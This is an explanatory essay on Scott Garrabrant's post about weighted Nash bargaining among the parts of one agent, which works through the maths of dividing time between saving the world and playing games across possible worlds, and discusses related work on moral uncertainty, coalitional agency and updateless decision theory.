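# "Respecting your Local Preferences": Scott Garrabrant on bargaining among the parts of one agent

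## The post and the bargaining rule it uses

"Respecting your Local Preferences" is a short post about how one person should divide time between conflicting wishes. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant published it on 26 November 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In his example, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The two thirds could outvote the one third, and then the person would never play again. Garrabrant thinks this arrangement would not last, and in his story the two sides reach a bargain that gives each some of the time.

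Garrabrant argues in this post that a person's wish to play should count as a separate party in each possible world the person might be in. Some of these worlds are easier to save than others, so it looks efficient to do all the gaming in the worlds where effort achieves least. He considers this unfair to the wish to play, because that wish is about the world the person is actually in, and games in some other world do nothing for it. He assumes that a person's wishes can be treated as parts, each with its own utility function (a numerical score of how well things go by that part's standards) and its own power (its weight in the bargain). He also assumes that the parts should follow a bargaining rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. Garrabrant defends that rule in earlier posts.

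Those posts belong to the same sequence of eight as this one, which is the sixth. Garrabrant posted the first on 21 November 2022 and the last on 21 December. He explained in comments that he had been holding the material back until the theory was firmer, but published it because readers wanted orientation after the collapse of FTX. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Among other things, Garrabrant hoped to give effective altruists a way to stop for fun without feeling guilty every time, which is roughly the problem of the video games. In the last post he admitted that he did not have the mathematics for a complete theory.

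### Utilities without a common unit

A utility function represents preferences as numbers. If someone's preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, then every outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The preferences don't completely determine these numbers. Nash (1950) noted in *The Bargaining Problem* that if $u$ is such a function, then so is $au + b$ for any positive $a$. Changing $b$ moves the zero and changing $a$ stretches the scale, but the person's choices stay the same.

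This freedom causes trouble when somebody adds up the utilities of two parties, though it is harmless for one party deciding alone. Suppose the gaming part scores an evening of play at 1 and the world-saving part scores an evening of work at 1. Multiplying all of the gaming part's scores by a thousand leaves its preferences unchanged, but the total now favours games. Adding the scores requires a conversion rate between the two scales, and neither part's preferences provide one. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the opening post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2022) takes this to mean that comparing utility between people makes no sense.

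### Multiplying instead of adding

An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

$$\mathbb{G}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] \;=\; \prod_x f(x)^{P(x)} \;=\; \exp\Big(\sum_x P(x)\ln f(x)\Big)$$

With equal probabilities, 4 and 9 have an ordinary average of 6.5 and a geometric average of 6. The right-hand form shows that maximising the geometric expectation also maximises the expected logarithm. The values must not be negative, and a single zero with any positive probability makes the whole product zero. Kelly betting (staking money to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth) and Thompson sampling (choosing each action with the probability one assigns to its being the best) fit the same pattern. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups them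 with Nash bargaining under the name "geometric rationality".

Weighted Nash bargaining puts the parties' gains in place of the values and their powers in place of the probabilities. It selects the option $o$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(o)-d_i\big)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is party $i$'s expected utility from option $o$, $w_i is its power, and $d_i$ is its utility at the zero point, the outcome used as the baseline for every party's gain. An option is eligible only if it gives each party $i$ at least $d_i$. Otherwise, two losses could multiply into a positive number, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), a later exposition of the sequence, points out.

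Choosing the zero point is hard, but once it is fixed, the scale of each party's utility function doesn't matter. Multiplying one party's utility function by a positive constant $c$ changes its factor in the product to $c^{w_i}(u_i(o)-d_i)^{w_i}$. This multiplies every option's score by $c^{w_i}$, so the best option stays the same. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* illustrates this with Alice, who earns dollars, and Bob, who earns yen. One can look for the largest product of dollars and yen without knowing the exchange rate. In the post on local preferences, Garrabrant multiplies the world-saving part's utility by an astronomically large constant and then remarks that it makes no difference. That part gets no extra time, even though the constant would make its utility dominate any sum.

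Suppose a share $t$ of the day goes to saving the world and the rest to games, and each part's utility is its own share of the time, $t$ or $1-t$. With powers of 2/3 and 1/3, the bargain maximises $t^{2/3}(1-t)^{1/3}$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac{2}{3t} = \frac{1}{3(1-t)}$, so $t = 2/3$. Out of fifteen waking hours, ten go to saving the world and five to games. The product is then about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for an even split, 0.43 if saving the world gets nine tenths of the time, and 0 if either part gets nothing.

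If we add the utilities instead, the weighted sum is $\frac{2}{3}at + \frac{1}{3}b(1-t)$, where $a$ and $b$ are whatever scales we pick for the two utilities. This is a straight line in $t$, so if $2a > b$, all the time goes to the world, and if $2a < b$, all of it goes to games. If $2a = b$, every division scores the same. With $a = b$, the larger part gets all the time, which is what the world-saving side proposes at the start of Garrabrant's story.

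The match between powers and hours depends on the utilities being linear. If the gaming part gets less out of each further hour, with utility $\sqrt{1-t}$, the bargain maximises $t^{2/3}(1-t)^{1/6}$ and leaves a fifth of the day for games. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of a party's preferences, though not on their scale. A weighted sum would also divide the day here, but the division would depend on the exchange rate. Games would get a sixteenth of the day if $a = b$, and a quarter if $b$ were twice $a$.

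### The argument from utilitarianism and egalitarianism

Indifference to scale is not enough to justify the rule, because letting one party dictate is also indifferent to scale. Garrabrant's main positive argument, in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, concerns someone who chooses for a group from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximises the average of everyone's utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever comes off worst. Garrabrant uses both words more narrowly than moral philosophers do. When a reader objected that utilitarians usually care about welfare and not about satisfying goals, Garrabrant agreed that he had meant preference utilitarianism. Another reader pointed out that the egalitarian's rule is the one behind John Rawls's theory of justice, and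 that philosophers dispute how egalitarian it is.

The utilitarian chooser needs to know the probabilities and the scales of the utility functions, while the egalitarian needs the scales and the zero points but not the probabilities. Badly set scales lead both to bad choices. Garrabrant imagines a Cookie Monster who gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. He also imagines an Oscar the Grouch who never gets above a bazillionth of a unit, so the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to cheering him up. Garrabrant sees some prospect of working out the probabilities and the zero points, but writes "I got nothing" about the scales.

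Garrabrant asks what one can do without a given scale for each party's utility. If the chooser already has the probabilities and the zero points, may randomise between options, and has some option that puts every party above zero, then there is a set of scales under which the utilitarian and the egalitarian make the same choice. That choice is the Nash solution.

The proof starts with each person's utility on an arbitrary scale. Let $x$ be the option that maximises the expected logarithm of utility, $\sum_i w_i \ln u_i$, where $w_i$ is the probability of being person $i$ and each utility is measured from its zero point. Everyone's utility at $x$ is positive, since a zero would make the sum minus infinity. Dividing each person's utility function by its value at $x$ only adds a constant to the sum, so $x$ still maximises it, and everyone's utility at $x$ is now 1.

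With these scales, $x$ is a utilitarian choice. If it were not, some option $y$ would have a weighted average utility of $1 + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon > 0$. Choosing $y$ with a small probability $p$ and $x$ otherwise would give person $i$ an expected utility of $1 + p\,(u_i(y) - 1)$, so the weighted average would rise at the rate $\varepsilon$ as $p$ grew from zero. The logarithm has slope 1 at the value 1, so the expected logarithm would also begin to rise at the rate $\varepsilon$. But $x$ maximises the expected logarithm, so no such $y$ exists. It follows that $x$ is also an egalitarian choice, because an option that raised anyone above 1 while keeping everyone else at 1 or more would have a weighted average above 1.

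In the example of the divided day, $x$ is the two-thirds split, and the new scales turn the utilities into $3t/2$ and $3(1-t)$. These are equal only at $t = 2/3$, so the egalitarian chooses that split. The utilitarian's weighted sum is $t + (1-t)$, which equals 1 for every $t$, so the utilitarian is indifferent among all the splits. When utilities are linear, therefore, only the egalitarian's criterion determines the split.

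Garrabrant at first overstated this result. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld asked in a comment whether he had shown that the Nash solution is the only outcome with the property. Garrabrant had shown only that it has the property, and he replied with a case in which other outcomes have it too. Three equally probable people, A, B and C, have utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $a \le 1$ and $b^2 + c^2 \le 1$. If A's utility is scaled down far enough, A is nearly always the worst off, so an egalitarian who maximizes only the minimum utility sets $a = 1$ and accepts almost any $b$ and $c$. Suitable scales for B and C can then make any point on the curve $b^2 + c^2 = 1$ the utilitarian choice, provided both get positive utility. A range of outcomes therefore passes both tests.

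Garrabrant corrected the post. The solution is unique if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility. If an outcome gives everyone 1 and is a utilitarian choice, it is the Nash solution because it maximises the expected logarithm of rescaled utility. For any option, the expected logarithm is at most the logarithm of the expectation, which is at most $\ln 1 = 0$, and this outcome reaches 0. With two parties, the solution is unique without the added condition, but the post on local preferences goes on to a bargain among six, where the condition is needed.

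The idea is much older. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves a version for parties with unequal powers, which is the version needed for a person split two thirds to one third. In this version, the powers are extra weights in the utilitarian's sum but don't enter the egalitarian's comparison.

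The coincidence has a weakness as a justification, because the scales that reconcile the two principles come from the Nash solution itself. The proof first finds $x$ and then chooses units that make everyone's utility 1 there, so the scales do not measure how much anyone cares. If the wish to save the world were a thousand times stronger than the wish to play, in some sense that allowed comparison, a utilitarian would want to use that fact, and the argument gives no reason to ignore it. Garrabrant answers that one might want Nash bargaining even then, for fairness. That will satisfy someone who already finds both principles appealing, but probably not anyone else.

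The rule's result also doesn't always fall between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones, even when the scales are fixed in advance. Rachmilevitch, in a 2023 paper on whether the Nash solution is more utilitarian or more egalitarian, shows that it does when two people divide a pie but may not when three do. Suppose the whole pie is worth 3 units to the first person, 2 to the second and half a unit to the third, with smaller slices worth proportionally less. The utilitarian principle gives the whole pie to the first person, and the egalitarian principle gives everyone about 0.35 units. Nash's rule gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets 0.67 units, more than under either principle.

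Nash argued from axioms. He considered two bargainers and set their utilities to zero for the case where they don't cooperate. He required that they never settle for an outcome if another would be better for both, and that they gain equally when their positions are symmetric. He also required that if they would agree on an outcome from a large set of options, they would still agree on it after losing some of the others. Only the outcome with the largest product of gains meets these conditions. His proof uses the same rescaling as Garrabrant's, moving that outcome to the point (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, which is the maximum. The options therefore fit inside a symmetric square in which (1, 1) is the only efficient and equal point. The bargainers would choose (1, 1) from that square,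 so by the condition about losing options they would also choose it from the original set.

Nash used the symmetry axiom to express equal bargaining skill. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dropped it in 1972 and arrived at the weighted rule. Anbarci and Sun report that Ehud Kalai found simpler axioms for that rule in 1977. Without symmetry, the axioms allow any division of power, so the two-thirds and one-third split in Garrabrant's example has to come from outside the axioms.

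## Dividing time between saving the world and playing games

In Garrabrant's story, the two parts of a person first agree to spend two thirds of their time saving the world and one third playing games. This works for a while, but then the world-saving part suggests checking how much control the person seems to have over the world's fate, compared with the other situations they might have been in. If their world is in the top 60 percent of possible worlds, they would work all the time, and otherwise they would play all the time. Games would then get 40 percent of the time on average instead of 33, and all the work would happen where it does the most good. Garrabrant chose 60 percent rather than two thirds so that both parts would gain.

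### The pooled model

Garrabrant checks the proposal with a small model that has five types of world, which count equally. In each one, the person presses one of two buttons at every time step. The first gives them some video games. The second saves the world with probability $\varepsilon i$ in world $i$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so an hour of effort achieves five times as much in world 5 as in world 1. The number $i$ is the world's leverage. A policy consists of five numbers $p_1,\dots,p_5$, where $p_i$ is the share of time the person would spend saving the world in world $i$.

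The world-saving part has power 2/3 and utility $S$, and the gaming part has power 1/3 and utility $G$:

$$S = p_1+2p_2+3p_3+4p_4+5p_5, \qquad G = 5-p_1-p_2-p_3-p_4-p_5.$$

Changing a utility's scale doesn't affect this kind of bargain, so $\varepsilon$ and Garrabrant's enormous constant in front of $S$ both drop out. The model's zero point is where each part gets nothing, and each utility is zero there. The bargain therefore maximises $S^{2/3}G^{1/3}$.

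Suppose the person moves an hour of work from world 2 to world 5 and an hour of play the other way. Total play stays the same and $S$ goes up, so the best policy puts work into the highest-leverage worlds first. To see how far down the work should go, take the logarithm of the score. Raising $p_i$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{2i}{3S}-\frac{1}{3G},$$

which is positive when $i > S/2G$. If the person works all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2, then $S = 12$ and $G = 2$, and the threshold is exactly 3. More work in worlds 1 or 2 would lower the score, less work in worlds 4 or 5 would lower it too, and in world 3 the person has just reached the point where further work stops paying. The logarithm of the score is concave, so no better policy exists further away.

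This is the policy the world-saving part proposed. Both parts do better under it than under the old arrangement, where two thirds of the time went to work in every world, $S$ was 10, and $G$ was about 1.67.

### Local and nonlocal preferences

Garrabrant accepts the calculation but thinks the model misdescribes the wish to play. In the model, the gaming part has one utility function that adds up play across all five worlds. A person who turns out to be in world 4 works all day under the new policy, and their wish to play counts as partly satisfied because there is plenty of play in worlds 1 and 2. But the part that wants to play wants to do it in its own world, so the gamers in worlds 3 to 5 have given up all their play and received nothing they care about.

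Garrabrant grants that an altruist might care equally about every world, and he sees no reason for such a person to favour one Everett branch (one of the parallel worlds in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) over the rest. That makes the wish to save the world nonlocal, while the wish to play is local. He says that when he asks his own gaming part about other branches, it doesn't much care. He also imagines asking it before it has learned which world it is in, and it prefers less total play spread evenly across all futures to more play concentrated in a few. Garrabrant infers that this part is a coalition of many versions of himself, who won't trade unlimited amounts of one version's play for another's.

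The second answer is weaker evidence than the first. A gaming part that isn't a coalition might also choose the even spread if it enjoyed each additional hour less than the one before. The gaming part's indifference to other branches is harder to explain by diminishing enjoyment.

*Geometric UDT*, a later essay inspired by Garrabrant's sequence, makes a similar distinction. In its example, a machine gives even odds to two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will soon find out which is true. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If both hypotheses are "nice neighbors", which count only what happens in the world where they are true, the best policy is to find out and then make the right thing, for an expected utility of 95. If both are "nosy neighbors", which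 count puppies or rainbows in every world, making rainbows everywhere has an expected utility of 100 and following the evidence still has only 95, so the machine makes rainbows whatever it learns. Garrabrant's world-saving part is a nosy neighbor, and his gamers are nice neighbors. One commenter disliked the name "nice neighbor", since such a neighbor would ignore the torture of everyone nearby.

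Elsewhere in the sequence, Garrabrant describes exploitation as maximising the total of something without regard for who gets it. Adding utilities within a group allows its members to exploit one another, while multiplying them prevents this. He says he endorses exploitation among some of his own parts but not others. He objects to the pooled model because it adds utilities where it should multiply them.

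Splitting a party into several doesn't change a weighted Nash bargain by itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, let moral theories bargain within a person who is unsure which is true, and use the person's credence in each theory as its power. They point out that two identical copies of a theory, with powers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, have the same effect as one copy with power $\alpha+\beta$, because $x^\alpha x^\beta = x^{\alpha+\beta}$. So five gaming parties that wanted more total play would reach the pooled result again. The split matters only because each gamer wants play in a different world. Garrabrant also doesn't favour games by splitting only the gaming side, since five world-saving parties that cared equally about every world would act exactly like one.

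### The split model

In the split model, each of the five worlds has its own gaming party, with power 1/15 and utility $1-p_i$. The world-saving part keeps its power of 2/3, or 10/15. The bargain now maximises

$$S^{10/15}\,(1-p_1)^{1/15}(1-p_2)^{1/15}(1-p_3)^{1/15}(1-p_4)^{1/15}(1-p_5)^{1/15}.$$

Garrabrant solves this without calculus. The score is the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: ten copies of $S$ and one copy of each gamer's utility. Since scale doesn't matter, he multiplies the first gamer's utility by 10, the second's by 20, and so on up to 50. The fifteen numbers then add up to

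$$10S + \sum_{i=1}^{5} 10i(1-p_i) = 10S + 150 - 10S = 150.$$

Their ordinary average is therefore 10 under every policy. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never above their ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. The rescaled score can't exceed 10, then, and it reaches 10 only if every one of the fifteen numbers is 10. For the gamers this means $10i(1-p_i) = 10$, so

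$$p_i = \frac{i-1}{i}.$$

This makes $S = 0+1+2+3+4 = 10$, as required. Out of 15 waking hours, the person plays for all 15 in world 1, 7.5 in world 2, 5 in world 3, 3.75 in world 4, and 3 in world 5.

Garrabrant used the same kind of rescaling to reconcile the utilitarian and the egalitarian, and here it leaves all six parties with 10.

The multiplier $i$ is the amount of world-saving lost to a full day of play in world $i$, since a full day of work there would have added $i$ to $S$. In the solution, each gamer's play reduces $S$ by exactly one unit, which allows a whole day of play in world 1 but only a fifth of a day in world 5. Of the maximum possible 15 units of $S$, the world-saving part gets 10 and each gamer uses up one, in proportion to their powers.

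Garrabrant says the wish to save world 1 is treated fairly even though the person never works there, because this wish counts every world and the person puts the effort into worlds where it achieves more. If some $p_i$ were 1, however, the gamer in that world would get nothing, and no amount of play in other worlds would make up for it. Bargaining never produces such a policy, since one party with zero utility makes the whole product zero.

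World 5 comes closest, with 80 percent of the time going to work. Garrabrant attributes the share above two thirds to the person's parts in other worlds, who also care what happens in world 5. They can push play there below a third, but each further cut takes a larger fraction of the gamer's remaining utility. Cutting play in world 5 from 20 percent to 10 would halve that gamer's utility while raising $S$ only from 10 to 10.5, so the score would fall.

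Garrabrant doesn't reject the argument that someone with unusually high leverage should work more. In this example they work twelve hours instead of ten, though they would work all fifteen under the pooled model. He considers only cooperation among versions of oneself, and leaves open whether a person should also cooperate with a much larger group of possible agents, which might lead to a different answer.

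### If the wish to save the world is local too

Garrabrant says only that the wish to save the world may be nonlocal. He doesn't calculate what happens if it is local, but the answer follows from his other assumptions. There are then five world-saving parties, each with power 2/15 and utility $ip_i$, and the score becomes a product of five separate pieces, one for each world:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{5}(ip_i)^{2/15}(1-p_i)^{1/15}.$$

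Leverage is now just the scale of a party's utility, so it has no effect, and the person spends two thirds of the time on work in every world. This matches a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for two parties mixing two basic options. If the zero point gives each party the worst it could get, Nash's rule has the same result as picking one party at random, with probability equal to its power, and letting it dictate. The division is also the same in every world if the wish to save the world is local and the wish to play is not. Leverage therefore matters only if the world-saving part cares about worlds other than its own.

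The table compares the three policies. It counts a full day of play in one world as 1.

| Policy | Share of play in worlds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Total play | World-saving score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Pooled | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Split | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 2.28 | 10 |

The split policy has more total play than the pooled one, even though total play is all that the pooled gaming part wants. It is still wasteful by the pooled model's standards, because $S$ would be 11.15 instead of 10 if the person took the same 2.28 days of play in the lowest-leverage worlds. The split policy loses that 1.15 by giving every gamer some play.

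The world-saving part gains nothing when the policy changes from flat to split, because the extra work in worlds 4 and 5 adds one unit to $S$ and the extra play in worlds 1 and 2 subtracts one.

### A general rule for the share of play

That tie is not a coincidence of the numbers 1 to 5. Suppose there are $n$ equally weighted worlds with leverages $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and average leverage $\bar\ell$. The world-saving part has power $w$, and the gamer in each world has power $(1-w)/n$. If the best policy includes some work in every world, then a small change in $p_i$ must leave the logarithm of the score unchanged:

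$$\frac{w\,\ell_i}{S} = \frac{1-w}{n(1-p_i)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_i(1-p_i) = \frac{(1-w)S}{nw}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every world, so again each gamer's play costs the same amount of world-saving. Adding up over all the worlds gives $n\bar\ell - S = (1-w)S/w$, and therefore $S = wn\bar\ell$. Putting this back into the equation gives the rule:

$$\text{share of play in world } i \;=\; 1-p_i \;=\; (1-w)\,\frac{\bar\ell}{\ell_i}.$$

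A person with average leverage spends a fraction $1-w$ of their time playing, as under the flat policy. Someone with twice the average leverage plays half as much. The highest possible $S$ is $n\bar\ell$, so the world-saving part gets a fraction $w$ of its maximum, the same as under the flat policy.

The rule gives a share above 1 when a world's leverage is less than $(1-w)$ times the average. In Garrabrant's example that limit is 1, so world 1 is exactly at the limit. Below it, the gamer plays all day and still reduces world-saving by less than the rule allows. The other parties divide the remainder, so the shares of play in the remaining worlds must be calculated from the earlier equation with the new value of $S$. The world-saving part then gets more than the fraction $w$ of its maximum.

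Garrabrant says he chose leverage that rises in equal steps for simplicity, and that it isn't the best model. Suppose instead that leverage goes up tenfold from each world to the next, from 1 to 10,000, with the powers as before, which may be closer to reality. The person then plays all day in the three lowest worlds, 92 percent of the time in the fourth, and 9 percent in the fifth. The world-saving part gets 82.5 percent of its maximum, compared with 67 percent under the flat policy. Under the pooled model, the person would work all the time in the fifth world and never in the others. The split model gives them a little under an hour and a half of games in a fifteen-hour day in the fifth world, so Garrabrant's protection for local preferences can become quite weak.

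### Who gains from bargaining across worlds

The person could also reach the flat division by waiting to learn which world they are in and then letting the two parts bargain over that world alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem for Nash's rule that separate and joint bargains can give different results. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in two moral theories and faces two decisions. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the money and the other to the killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny flips a coin for each, and both theories have an expected score of 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and each theory scores 9 out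 of a possible 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can bargain over all of life's decisions at once, so a usable theory needs smaller bargains to give consistent answers.

Jenny's theories can trade because each cares most about a different decision. The two parts in the pooled model can trade for a similar reason: one cares where the work happens, and the other doesn't care where the play happens. In the split model, no change from the flat policy can benefit everyone, because a gamer gains nothing from play in another world and $S$ can rise above 10 only if at least one gamer plays less.

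The change from flat to split therefore only moves play between gamers. Those in worlds 1 and 2 gain, and the one in world 3 keeps a third of the day. The gamers in worlds 4 and 5 drop from a third to a quarter and a fifth, and get nothing in return. They still count as gaining from the bargain in Garrabrant's model, because he measures their gains from a zero point of no play. If they could fall back on the flat division, they would have no reason to agree to anything else.

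## What the bargain needs: parties, worlds and a starting point

Garrabrant's calculation takes as given a list of parties, a list of worlds with their probabilities, and a zero point for each party. Each of these affects how much the person plays.

### Who counts as a party

In an earlier post of the sequence, Garrabrant calls the line between adding and multiplying the "AM-GM boundary", after the arithmetic and geometric means. A member of a group inside the boundary can lose everything for the sake of the total, but a separate party can't. An ordinary Nash bargain between people already has such a boundary, because each person averages over uncertain outcomes and the bargain multiplies only those averages.

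Garrabrant illustrates a boundary drawn too wide with an agent that learns by acting. Each day the agent picks an action and gets a reward, and it has several hypotheses about how its environment responds. One hypothesis is right about everything except a single action, which it wrongly predicts will get the agent eaten by wolves. If that hypothesis starts out probable enough, an agent that averages expected reward over all its hypotheses will never take the action, so it will never learn that there are no wolves. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. It is equivalent to a weighted Nash bargain in which each hypothesis is a party whose utility is the chance that the agent takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. The agent therefore sometimes tries the feared action, survives, and drops the false hypothesis.

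Garrabrant warns that if a boundary is drawn too tightly, one could end up choosing actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximise anything. For example, a donor may be able to save ten people through one charity or one person through another. If all eleven people are separate parties with equal power, and the donor picks the first charity with probability $x$, the bargain maximises $x^{10}(1-x)$. This gives $x = 10/11$, so one time in eleven the donor saves one person instead of ten.

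Garrabrant thinks that where to draw the line depends on context. He raises the same question about his family, his country and his species, and suggests that it may be wise to draw the line narrowly while one is still learning.

"Respecting your Local Preferences" treats a person's preferences in different worlds as separate parties, but not their preferences on different days. Suppose a person has a deadline tonight, so effort achieves five times as much today as tomorrow. If the wish to play games is one party across both days, the person works all of today and plays all of tomorrow. If it is a separate party on each day, the person also plays for three of today's fifteen waking hours. Most people would probably accept the first arrangement, since they will be around to enjoy tomorrow's games. One commenter on the sequence proposed adding utilities within groups whose members are willing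 to make sacrifices for each other, and multiplying between groups. By that test, the days belong in one group and the worlds in separate groups, provided Garrabrant has described his gaming part correctly.

Splitting a moral theory into identical copies doesn't change the rule's result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage over acting on whichever theory one finds most probable, since a theory can lose its lead under that policy if two versions of it are counted separately.

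Merging parties into groups is less harmless. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* shows that two groups may not reach the result that all their members would reach by bargaining together. Suppose two groups of two people can share 12 units if they cooperate. If all four bargain together, with equal power and a zero point of 0 units each, they take 3 units each. Now suppose the groups bargain instead, and each group's score is the geometric mean of its members' shares. Without a deal, each member of the first group would have 2 units and each member of the second would have 1. The groups measure their gains from those no-deal scores, so they maximise $(x-2)(y-1)$ with $x + y = 6$, where $x$ and $y$ are the shares per member. Members of the first group then get 3.5 units each, and members of the second get 2.5.

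The difference disappears if the groups' zero points are also nothing, as they are in Garrabrant's split model. If the five gamers bargained as a bloc, with power 1/3 and the geometric mean of their utilities as its score, the person would play exactly the same hours.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applies internal bargaining to AI systems in *Coalitional agency*. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests, and asks whether they might resist being simplified into a single goal. Ngo names Garrabrant's sequence as a significant influence and takes from it the claim that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He doesn't adopt Garrabrant's formula, and he lists several other bargaining solutions to investigate. He also worries that an agent may become as dysfunctional as an ageing organisation if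 every subagent has a say in every decision, and suggests, among other remedies, giving each subagent its own area of responsibility. He describes all of this as speculative.

### Which worlds count

In the split model, the person follows a policy made for all five worlds even after learning which one is real. Decision theorists call this updateless. According to LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the probabilities used to evaluate actions change over time under an updateful theory, while under updateless decision theory (UDT) one always maximises expected utility using the original probabilities. The person in world 5 works two extra hours a day because of a bargain with versions of themselves in worlds that turned out not to be real.

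Garrabrant calls his model "sort of the most updateless version" because it allows as much trade across worlds as possible. He can see a case for playing more than the model allows, since the parts in other worlds are not there to enforce their wishes, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. This seems right for someone with high leverage, but in world 1 the person plays all day only because effort achieves more in other worlds. If the two parts bargained over world 1 alone, they would cut play to a third of the day.

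The protection for the wish to play also weakens if the person's world was improbable to begin with. Garrabrant's five worlds are equally likely, but suppose a world has prior probability $q$, so that its gamer has power $(1-w)q$, where $w$ is the power of the world-saving part. If leverage there is so high that work in other worlds hardly counts, the bargain comes down to maximising $p^{w}(1-p)^{(1-w)q}$, where $p$ is the share of time spent working. The share of play is then

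$$1-p = \frac{(1-w)q}{w+(1-w)q}.$$

With $w = 2/3$ and $q = 1/5$, this share is 1/11, or about 82 minutes of a fifteen-hour day. With $q = 1/1000$, it is about 0.05 percent, or 27 seconds. Any work that counts in other worlds raises the share, so the formula gives a minimum for each world, but that minimum approaches zero as the world becomes less probable. Garrabrant addresses the argument to people who find that they have surprisingly high leverage, and they may get less protection as that leverage becomes more surprising.

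Improbable worlds also affect how people should act in other worlds. If we add a sixth type of world to Garrabrant's five, with a prior probability of one in a hundred and a leverage of 2,000, nearly all the world-saving that the person could do is in the sixth world, and the best policy is to play all day in the other five. Someone in world 5 who used to work twelve hours a day would stop working altogether.

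A commenter under the post raised a similar worry, that large bargains may depend too much on the priors, and recommended Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's discussion of small worlds (one decision at a time) and grand worlds (many decisions together). Jenny's two decisions come from that discussion, and her payoffs show why she does better with a joint bargain. The first number is the score from a total utilitarian theory, and the second is from common-sense morality.

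| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Each score in the table is the sum of two parts, one for each decision. For the utilitarian theory, the donation adds or subtracts 9.5 points and the killing only 0.5. For common-sense morality, these amounts are reversed. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the amounts have no effect because they only set the scales of the two utility functions. In a joint bargain, each theory can concede the decision that matters less to it in exchange for the one worth 9.5 points. The lowest score either theory gets from any efficient option is −10. Relative to that score, the compromise gives each theory a gain of 19, compared with 10 from the two coin flips.

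Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that someone who maximises expected value across moral theories gets the same answer whether they decide issues separately or together, if the theories agree that the issues are separable. Garrabrant's person doesn't get the same answer both ways, and a full bargain would have to cover every decision in every world. In later work, Ngo suggests that subagents who can't foresee every situation should bargain over ways of making decisions. For instance, they might agree to give each subagent sole charge of one type of decision.

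### Bargaining between hypotheses about values

In *Geometric UDT*, the AI researcher Abram Demski uses bargaining to limit the damage that updatelessness can do. If his hypotheses about puppies and rainbows are both nosy neighbors, the machine's policies have these values:

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
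| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless choice, always making rainbows, is a catastrophe if people love puppies. Demski doesn't rule out nosy hypotheses, because he thinks human values may well be nosy. He treats the choice as a Nash bargain between the two hypotheses, with the updateful policy as the zero point. Each hypothesis must do at least as well as it would if the machine followed the evidence, which here means at least 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. More puppies mean fewer rainbows, so no policy gives both hypotheses more than following the evidence does. If each thing were easier to make in the world where people value the other, both hypotheses could gain from a trade.

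A commenter objected that always making rainbows is the right answer. The commenter argued that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this holds if the even odds are simply the best description of what people want. But he replied that if the odds express uncertainty about people's true values, his proposal is better by those values, whatever they are.

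That reply is too strong. If people value rainbows in every world, always making rainbows gives them 200, while Demski's proposal gives them 100. The proposal is better understood as insurance, which guarantees puppy lovers 90 instead of 0 but lowers expected utility by 5. The commenter could reasonably decline it if only expected utility matters.

Demski acknowledges another weakness, which arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites and any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of gains is then zero for every eligible policy, so the bargain can't favour a policy that would benefit all the other hypotheses. He suggests that with a very broad set of hypotheses, the agreement of a winning coalition may have to be enough.

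Demski's zero point would affect Garrabrant's two models very differently. An updateful person follows the flat division. With that division as the zero point, the person in the pooled model still plays in worlds 1 and 2 and works in the other three, but the person in the split model keeps to the flat division, because any other policy would make some party worse off.

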